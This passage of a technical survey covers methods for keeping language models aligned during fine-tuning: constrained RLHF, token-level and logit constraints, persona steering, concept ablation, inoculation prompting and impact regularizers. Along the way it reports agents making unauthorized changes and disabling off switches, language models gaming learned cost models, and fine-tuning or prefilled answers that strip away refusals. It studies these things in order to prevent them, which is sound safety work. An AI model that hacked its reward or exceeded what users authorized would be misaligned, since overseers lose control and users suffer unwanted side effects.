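| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
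|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The fifth row shows the problem, with an average cost well below zero but almost a quarter of responses unsafe. RePO reduced that share by nearly two-thirds and slightly improved helpfulness, whereas Safe RLHF made responses less helpful. But 8.54% of responses were still unsafe, so training did not fully enforce the constraint on every response. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe than the cost model did, although the responses it rated came from a different mix of prompts.

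A simpler option is to give each important group of prompts its own limit and multiplier, which the constrained problem already allows. However, the developer has to know the groups in advance and sample enough prompts from each. A batch of 100 prompts would include only about three on medication doses.

### Limits on the worst responses

Other methods focus on the tail of the cost distribution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of a chosen percentage of the worst outcomes. If 98 responses to a prompt cost 0 and two cost 50, the overall average is 1, but the average of the worst 5% is 20. Computing CVaR separately for each prompt reveals when a model usually answers a question well but occasionally gives a terrible answer.

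Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher than the reference model's at any rank. In practice, they use a looser constraint. They add up the differences at the ranks where the new model's cost is lower and require the total to reach a threshold, which was 10 in their experiments.

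The constraint counts ranks where the new model is worse as zero improvement. Suppose the reference model's two responses cost 0 and 10, and the new model's cost −30 and 15. The improvements count as 30 and 0, which average 15, so the new model passes even though its worst response costs more than the reference model's. The proof that risk falls by at least the threshold requires that no rank gets worse, which Chittepu and colleagues say is typically close to true by the end of training. The constraint can also give the worst ranks more weight, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR.

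They tested several versions on Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model classified 55% of responses as safe before this training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% with the CVaR weights. Equal weights gave 92%, so the improvement came from the emphasis on the tail. But the CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost.

The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. A version that emphasizes the tail more gradually did better, at 30.4% less harmful and 20.7% more harmful. Safe RLHF was judged less harmful than the starting model in 68.1% of comparisons and more harmful in 11.5%, so even a limit on the average cost reduced harm on requests outside the training set.

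### Errors in the measurement

All these limits apply to measured costs, which can be wrong, for example because of sampling error. If 40 of 1,000 sampled responses are harmful, the measured rate is 4%, but a true rate of 5% is still just within a one-sided 95% confidence bound. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this by requiring the model to meet the limit with high probability. This guarantee covers only the average cost on prompts like the sampled ones.

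More samples can't correct a faulty cost model. The cost model in *Safe RLHF* classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. Training also tends to push the language model toward responses that the cost model misjudges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys many cases in which a learned score became unreliable under strong optimization. Dai, Chen and colleagues measured one reason for this. Their reward model picked the better of two responses 75.9% of the time when the responses resembled its training data, but only 58.1% when they contained tokens that the data didn't support. As training went on, the language model produced more responses with unsupported tokens. A learned cost model has the same weakness, so a language model can meet its cost limit by shifting to harmful responses that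 the cost model scores as safe.

The last saved model may also violate a limit that training met on average. The standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average over all training steps, and only under assumptions that large networks don't satisfy. Moskovitz and colleagues show a run in which the multipliers and rewards swung widely until the end. Developers should therefore measure the costs of the model they plan to release, on prompts they didn't use in training.

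### Why the KL term stays

Most of these methods keep a KL penalty, which Peng and colleagues justify by the risk of overoptimizing an inaccurate reward. The penalty also limits changes in behavior that neither the reward model nor the cost model measures. For example, a limit on 14 kinds of harm doesn't directly stop a model from flattering its users, and a helpfulness reward may even encourage flattery.

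Combining the terms takes some care. *Safe RLHF* divides the training signal by 1 + λ to keep its size stable. If only the reward carried the KL penalty, a multiplier of 9 would shrink the penalty to a tenth. The researchers therefore subtract half of it from the reward and add the other half to the cost. With *k* as the log ratio between the two models,

$$\frac{\big(r - \tfrac{\beta}{2}k\big) - \lambda\big(c + \tfrac{\beta}{2}k\big)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}k$$

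so the KL penalty keeps the same strength however high the multiplier goes. But each round used the previous round's model as its new reference, so the penalty never tied the final model to the original Alpaca. The training also included ordinary instruction-following examples, which gave the model another reason to keep its general abilities.

KL can also be a constraint. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the controller Ziegler's group used to hold KL near a target acts as a Lagrange multiplier on a KL limit. A developer can therefore set a KL limit alongside the limits on harm and let training adjust the weight on each.

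A KL penalty can also work against the preferences that training is supposed to teach. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimal model may still favor the worse of two responses if the reference model strongly favored it. Suppose the reference makes the worse response 20 times as likely, the better one earns 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1. The reward difference raises the better response's relative odds by a factor of *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, so the worse response is still 2.7 times as likely. Yang and colleagues keep the KL penalty and add a constraint that pushes the model to make the preferred response in each pair the more likely one.

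## Losses and training interventions aimed at one behavior

To protect one behavior during supervised fine-tuning, a developer can change the loss, the model's internal activations or the prompts in the training data. The developer can't set a limit on scores for unwanted behavior, because supervised fine-tuning produces no new responses to score.

### Protecting the first few tokens

Refusals are an obvious behavior to protect, and they depend heavily on how a response starts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each response for it with "I apologize, but I cannot".

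Fine-tuning can remove this protection quickly. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's harmful rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the start of the response. Qi and colleagues therefore replaced the usual loss with one that restrains the early tokens:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \ln \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

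The gradient shows what this does. At each token it equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2/(1 + *ρ*<sup>β<sub>t</sub></sup>), where *ρ* is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Qi and colleagues set β<sub>t</sub> to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which gives these multipliers:

| Rise in the token's probability | First token | Tokens 2–5 | Later tokens |
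|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

Training therefore almost stops raising the probability of any of tokens 2–5 once that token is ten times as likely as before. A token that starts at 50% can at most double in probability, so its multiplier never falls below 0.4, and the model can still learn tasks whose openings are already plausible under the reference model.

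The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses, ordinary loss | Harmful responses, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
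| Grade-school math | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The summaries and database queries contained nothing harmful, so their effect on refusals is a true side effect. The constraint removed most of it with little downside. Math accuracy dropped by 4.3 points, though a Gemma model in the same test showed no drop.

The constraint preserves the reference model's refusals, including their weakness to attacks that supply the start of an answer. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original chat model continues with harmful content 42.1% of the time. Fixing this requires different training data, and Qi and colleagues reduced the rate to 2.8% with examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20–100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard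 DPO did.

The opening of a response is also a poor indicator of emergent misalignment. Advice to take a large dose of sleeping pills can begin with the same friendly sentence as good advice, so there is little reason to expect a constraint on the first five tokens to prevent such misalignment.

### Holding the scores of refusal words

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, protect particular words instead of positions. Their method, safety token regularization, uses logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. It adds a penalty for any change in the logits of a few safety tokens *k*:

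$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} \big(\ell^{\mathrm{ref}}_{t,k} - \ell_{t,k}\big)^2$$

Here *L*<sub>CE</sub> is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the sum runs over every position in the fine-tuning examples. Bach and Tran took the tokens, "I", "cannot" and "can't", from the standard phrases that aligned models use to refuse. A developer needs to know how the model refuses, but doesn't need any harmful prompts.

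Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a set of over 50,000 ordinary instructions, raised its share of harmful responses from 0% to 31.7%. This was at the larger of two sizes of LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. A penalty that held the logit of "I" steady during training kept the share at 0%, and holding "cannot" kept it at 0.6%. After training on 100 harmful examples instead, the share was 62.3% without the penalty and 0% with either word held. A Llama 3 model was harder to protect. Its share of harmful responses was 12.7% before training on the harmful examples and 47.3% after training without the penalty. With the penalty, it was 13.5% when holding "I", 7.7% when holding "cannot" and 4.0% when holding both.

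Keeping a token's logit fixed doesn't keep its probability fixed, because the probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. Suppose "can" and "cannot" are the only two options and both have a logit of 2, so each has a probability of 50%. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "can" to 4 and leaves "cannot" at 2, the probability of "cannot" drops to 12%, but the penalty for changing its logit is still zero.

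Bach and Tran found that holding randomly chosen tokens also made the model safer, so it is unclear why the method works so well. In a setting where ordinary LoRA training had become unstable, the penalty also raised average accuracy on eight commonsense tests from 54.8% to 70.8%, a gain with no obvious connection to refusals. The penalty may act partly as a weak general anchor that uses only a few tokens.

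Some of the other tests identified refusals by matching keywords. This is risky when the training loss acts on the same words, because optimizing against a narrow detector can improve the measured result without removing the behavior. The harmful-response rates above are more convincing because they come from a separate classifier.

### Preventive steering

Other methods leave the loss alone and change the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Preventive steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a persona vector, a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait such as malice or sycophancy. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, give the recipe:

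1. Prompt a model to answer questions while showing the trait, and again while showing its opposite. Use a second model to discard answers that don't fit.
2. Run both sets of answers through the model to be fine-tuned, and average its activations over the response tokens.
3. Subtract the second average from the first to get the persona vector *v*.
4. During fine-tuning, add a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* at one layer, at every token:

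$$\tilde{h} = h + \varepsilon v$$

5. Remove the vector after training.

Lambert explains that steering works because the model no longer needs to shift in the vector's direction to fit the data. As a toy example, let *a* be the amount of the trait that the model's own weights produce, starting at 0, and let ε be the amount the vector adds. Suppose the data fit best when the total is 1. Training then minimizes (*a* + ε − 1)<sup>2</sup>, so *a* moves to 1 − ε. The weights learn the whole trait without steering and none of it when ε is 1. When ε is 2, *a* ends at −1, so once the developer removes the vector, the model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

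Grant and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on openly malicious answers. The model's initial loss on this data was lowest at a steering strength ε of 0.75. With more steering, the gradient began to push against the trait. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's activations along the "evil" direction, but after training with ε at 2, the activations measured without the vector were lower than the original model's.

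A language model then rated how evil the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 with steering. On milder data, steering reduced it from 34.3 to 1.3. The effect depended on the vector's direction, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

The toy model isn't the full explanation. Forcing the gradient along the "evil" direction to point away from the trait, without any steering, gave a score of 0.5 instead of 90.0 after one pass through the data. Merely deleting that part of the gradient gave 89.6, so the model evidently has other ways to reach the same behavior.

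Steering can also block behavior the developer wanted. In a version of the data with every response in capitals, ordinary fine-tuning produced output that was 99.4% capital letters, compared with 50.8% with steering. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the malice but also blocked the capitals.

Kaczér and colleagues tested preventive steering against emergent misalignment. After training on harmful medical advice, their model gave misaligned answers to 19.75% of general questions without steering and 0.17% with it. Steering also reduced the rate of harmful medical answers from 51.7% to 29.7%. This is useful if the harmful advice was in the data by mistake, but would be a failure if the developer wanted the model to learn it. In a reinforcement learning experiment on grade-school math, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without steering but fell to 38.3% with it.

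#### What a persona vector carries with it

The developer has to name the trait in advance and find a way to produce examples of it. A vector for one trait sometimes helps against another. Grant and colleagues found that strong steering with the "evil" vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2 after training on sycophantic data, but the sycophancy vector lowered malice only from 91.7 to 81.4. They could predict both results from the gradients of the original model, so a developer can run a check that takes little compute before training. The check isn't fully reliable, because the gradient looked favorable for hallucination, yet steering reduced that trait only from 99.3 to 86.0.

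The hallucination vector also affects refusals. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers with increasing amounts of steering:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
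| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. The change in refusals was mostly an improvement, and some of it probably reversed damage done by the hallucination data. But the change was unintended, and testing on MMLU would not have revealed it, because accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points as the steering increased.

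Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. The share of harmful requests that Llama answered rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. For the larger Qwen model, unsafe compliance rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest but fell from 67% to 61% on another test. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise.

### Concept ablation

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, do the opposite of steering. They remove the unwanted concept from the activations during training, so that the model can't use it to fit the data. If *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on are perpendicular directions of length one that represent unwanted concepts, the method replaces the activations with

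$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_i (h \cdot u_i)\, u_i$$

The projection sets the activations to zero along each direction. It also blocks the gradient there, so training gets no signal to strengthen the concept.

The method doesn't require knowing in advance how the model will misbehave. It uses standard statistical tools to extract candidate directions from activations on the training data, or on a fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts. A person then reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and decides which directions to remove. When the training data was insecure code, text about crime, violence or secrets activated some of the directions.

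Concept ablation cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the training task, which was to write insecure code. The reduction was 18-fold in a Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model. Training on fewer examples also reduces misalignment, but the ablated models were much less misaligned than models trained that way to the same level of skill at the task. Ablating directions a person had chosen by reading worked better than ablating random ones.

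It isn't clear whether removing the concepts from the activations or blocking the gradient matters more. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the concepts from the activations but let the gradient through. This worked almost as well as the full method in one model and not at all in the other, where blocking only the gradient recovered most of the effect. Grant and colleagues found that deleting the gradient along a single persona vector barely helped, which suggests that success depends on finding enough of the directions a model could use.

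The method's main weakness is that someone has to recognize the bad concept among the candidates, and the tools have to separate it from useful ones. The method failed on a task where the model had to tell a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns, because the researchers couldn't isolate such closely related concepts. Even a perfect projection removes only the chosen concept, so the model may still generalize badly through another that nobody thought to remove.

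### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, which the developer leaves out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to grade-school math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated prompts in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they began with an instruction to capitalize, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

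They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of insecure code and one containing only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It greatly reduced misalignment in all three. The models still learned the narrow behavior, so the insecure-code model went on writing insecure code.

#### Why asking for the trait reduces it

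Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's general behavior. Under cross-entropy loss, the push on a training token's score is one minus the token's current probability. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99, but an instruction to speak Spanish that raises the probability to 90% reduces the push to 0.10. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns them.

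The wording of the prompt matters in the way this account predicts. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned that the assistant's code often has subtle errors worked, while a very similar prompt without that detail did not. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment in which Alice wrote in capitals.

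Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that elicit a trait more strongly before training are better at preventing the model from learning it. They also saw a case of overinoculation, in which the prompt elicited more of a trait than the training called for and the trait then declined, as in the steering example with ε = 2.

Grant and colleagues measured surprise directly, as the average loss on malicious answers. It was 3.70 nats per token without a prompt, 3.36 with an inoculation prompt, 3.83 with a neutral prompt and 3.97 with steering at its usual strength. Inoculation lowered the loss and steering raised it, so the two methods work somewhat differently. When a model already had the trait, steering left it 61 points less malicious than ordinary training on the same data did, while inoculation left it less than one point less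 malicious.

A competing explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when it sees the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that any consistent pattern in the training data, such as a fixed system prompt, can have this effect. If any cue were enough, neutral prompts should work, but in Grant and colleagues' tests they left 95% of the malice in place. However, a single fixed prompt reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, while switching among three prompts reduced it only to 41.1. So part of the protection probably depends on tying the trait to a particular prompt, and similar prompts can later bring the trait back.

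#### Finding a prompt that works

The developer has to know which trait to name, and small changes in wording can matter. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning "malice" prevented almost all emergent misalignment from insecure code, while prompts that only mentioned being "evil" prevented somewhat less. The developer doesn't need to know what the trigger is when the data contains a hidden one. A prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when the user's message contains "an unusual token" worked, whereas a prompt that just called the assistant evil was much less effective.

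The model also has to be able to follow the instruction. In Kaczér and colleagues' medical-advice experiment, inoculation only halved a 7-billion-parameter model's misalignment, from 19.75% to 9.75%, but it was more effective in a larger model. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three cases where prompting fails. In one, the data taught a model to write French in a cipher it didn't know, and the goal was for it to learn the French without the cipher. In another, a safety-trained model refused to produce hate speech on request. In the third, a base model followed instructions unreliably.

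Their solution replaces the prompt with a small set of LoRA weights. They train these weights only on examples of the unwanted trait, then freeze them and leave them attached while a second set learns from the real data. Afterward they discard the first set. This suppressed the unwanted trait in all three cases, though only partly in the base model. Random weights of the same size did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, so the first set has to learn the trait for the method to work.

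The examples of the trait can come from an unrelated source. A developer could therefore train the weights once and reuse them, but would still have to decide which trait to put in them. The simplest version retained less of the wanted behavior than inoculation prompting did. The differences between methods were too uncertain to say how much better the new method is.

### Chat-template tokens

The same few formatting tokens, such as the markers that open the user's and assistant's turns, appear in every chat conversation and every fine-tuning example. A change tied to these tokens during fine-tuning could therefore affect later conversations on any subject. Token-Regularized Finetuning, from *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (June 2026), applies regularization to these chat-template tokens.

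Two findings support looking there. Betley and colleagues' experiment with a base model showed that the chat format alone can strongly affect how often a model gives misaligned answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognizing harmful content are much clearer at the tokens that introduce the assistant than at the words of the response, even when the researchers inserted those tokens partway through a response.

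A developer can choose these tokens from the chat template alone, without naming a trait, collecting examples of it or recognizing a bad concept. But the constraint applies to good and bad changes alike. A company that wants its house style in every conversation may need the model to learn it through the same tokens that emergent misalignment depends on. Constraining only the template tokens also doesn't stop the model from learning bad behavior tied to a prompt's subject or wording.

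## Impact regularizers: penalties for changing more than the task needs

Most targeted constraints protect only what someone thought to specify. Impact regularizers try to avoid this limitation by penalizing an agent for any change to its environment or its future options. The agent is often a simulated robot on a small grid.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward ignores vases. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls, electrical sockets and many other things to damage. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to do harm than good. The paper therefore suggests penalizing change in general, or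 giving the agent a limited budget of impact.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of the later proposals in one form:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\mathrm{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the environment at step *t*, *R*<sub>spec</sub> is the reward the designer wrote, *b*<sub>t</sub> is a baseline state, *d* measures the deviation from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A bad choice of *b*, *d* or λ can itself cause bad behavior.

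### Measuring the deviation

An obvious measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this treats breaking one vase the same as breaking a hundred. Once the task requires something irreversible, further damage costs nothing. They propose relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all states:

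$$d_{\mathrm{RR}}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\mathrm{reach}(b_t, s) - \mathrm{reach}(s_t, s),\, 0\big)$$

In the simplest version, reach(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't.

In one example, an agent moves on a grid with two rows and three columns. It starts in the top left square, earns 1 for reaching the top right square, and loses 0.1 for each move. A vase stands in the square between them. Walking through the vase takes two moves and breaks it, while going around takes four. Without an impact penalty, the agent breaks the vase, because that scores 0.8 instead of 0.6.

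There are 11 possible states. In five, the vase is intact and the agent is in one of the other squares; in the other six, the vase is broken. If the agent goes around the vase, it can still reach all 11 states. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the five intact states, a deviation of 5/11, or about 0.45. If the agent is penalized for this once, its score falls to 0.8 − 0.45λ, so it goes around whenever λ is above about 0.44. The designer has to include the vase's condition in the description of a state, but doesn't have to write a penalty for breaking vases.

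Relative reachability needs a comparison between every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead asks how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a few other goals. A later version of the formula is

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

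where *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the future reward the agent could collect for goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal, and ∅ means doing nothing.

The other goals can be random. In the vase example, each of the 11 states gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent settles in the best state it can reach. Ignoring travel time, that state is worth 0.92 on average if the agent can reach all 11 states, and 0.86 if it breaks the vase and can reach only six. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the average by about 0.06, even though nobody chose a goal that involves vases. Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in one of Turner and colleagues' grids.

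AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage changes people would welcome.

### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may stop other people from changing things. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took it off the belt. They could have reached their own goal just as quickly without touching the sushi.

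The remedy is an inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The diner then eats the sushi whether or not the agent acts, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own useful work. In another grid, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so keeping it intact counted as a deviation, and the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

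Stepwise inaction fixes this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. The penalty applies once to each change, and the agent gains nothing by reversing it. However, a simple comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the comparison misses the break because, by the time the vase lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The designer can catch this by simulating the futures that follow from the action and from inaction, and comparing them.

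Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grids:

| Version of AUP | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off switch on | Keeps a rescued vase safe | Lets a moving pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, with simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise, without simulation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
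| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Penalty on losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The version that passed every test can still fail to prevent a side effect. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase. With the simulation, the agent receives the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start.

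That gives the agent a reason to close the door, but it can also bring back the incentive to break a rescued vase. Lindner and colleagues argue that existing baselines either allow both kinds of offsetting or prevent both. One proposed solution keeps rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, but this gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down.

Inaction can also be a dangerous baseline. If a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, and almost any other damage looks acceptable compared with a crash. Amodei and colleagues suggest instead using a policy known to be safe as the baseline, even if it isn't very good at the task.

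### Strength, and a test in SafeLife

A strong penalty can stop the agent from acting. In most of Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal earns 1 but ends the episode, along with any chance to pursue other goals. The scaled penalty for losing that chance is λ, so finishing is worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes when λ is above 1. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering λ by a single step could take the agent straight from inaction to harm.

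Adjusting λ can't fix a poor deviation measure either. In one of their examples, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste, so it would choose a small amount of toxic waste over a larger amount of oxygen. A high λ makes the system shut the plant down, and a lower one lets it release the toxic waste.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and warned that impact measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. Its reward does not depend on the green cells, and its side-effect score measures how far those cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

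Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. They then compared AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Reward relative to PPO |
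|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, and in three of them it didn't reduce the reward. The size of the benefit is less certain. On the first task, AUP left 28% of PPO's side effects, but in a separate set of runs with the same settings it left just over half. The researchers also tested the agents on levels used in training, and side effects tended to increase when the agents trained on more levels.

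A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting layout prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the tasks, but agents using it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, these agents usually earned no reward, which is the expected weakness of comparing against the starting state. AUP's penalty usually reached a final strength of 0.1. At 0.5, AUP agents became more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving.

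### The analogy with KL anchoring

KL anchoring has the same three parts as an impact regularizer. The reference model is the baseline, KL divergence is the deviation measure, and β is the strength. This is only an analogy, and the papers on impact regularizers don't draw it. Lindner and colleagues come closest when they suggest measuring impact as a divergence between the probabilities of world states under the agent's actions and under the baseline, but they knew of no one who had tried it.

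Unlike an impact regularizer, KL divergence doesn't account for the consequences of actions. As Kwa and colleagues define it for an agent, it compares the actions of two policies in the states that the trained policy reaches. If fine-tuning raises the chance that a coding agent deletes a user's backups from 1% to 2% and changes nothing else, the divergence is only 0.004 nats. A harmless new style of code comments could produce a far larger divergence. If the reference model already deletes the backups every time, continuing to do so adds nothing to the divergence.

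An impact penalty could detect the deleted backups in all these cases, but it is poorly suited to chat. Dangerous medical advice changes nothing outside the conversation until someone follows it, so computing the penalty would require predicting what the reader does next. An impact penalty therefore offers no straightforward protection against emergent misalignment in a chatbot.

KL anchoring resembles the stepwise baseline more than the other two. At each token, the penalty compares the trained model with the reference model given the text so far, even if the reference model would hardly ever have written that text. This creates a version of the open-door problem. If the reference model tends to finish a harmful answer once it has begun, as Qi and colleagues' chat model often did, most of the penalty for such an answer may come from its opening. After that, stopping to correct the answer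 could add more KL divergence than finishing it.

The baseline is usually better in KL anchoring than in impact regularization. A reference model is more like the safe but imperfect policy that Amodei and colleagues suggested as a baseline than like a robot standing still. With a very high β, the model keeps behaving as it did before fine-tuning, whereas an agent with a very high λ may do nothing.

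### Language-model agents

Language models now send email, edit calendars and run code, so they can cause the kind of side effects that impact regularizers address. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and checked every change they made against a list of changes the user had authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. It fell to 4.1% when tasks with ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first, were also excluded.

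There is little work on training language-model agents with an impact penalty. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, write that research on these agents has mostly studied side effects during evaluation. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an automatic grader that separately checks for unrequested side effects, such as extra items in a shopping cart, and takes off more points for serious ones. A developer could use such a score as a training reward, which would be close to an impact penalty.

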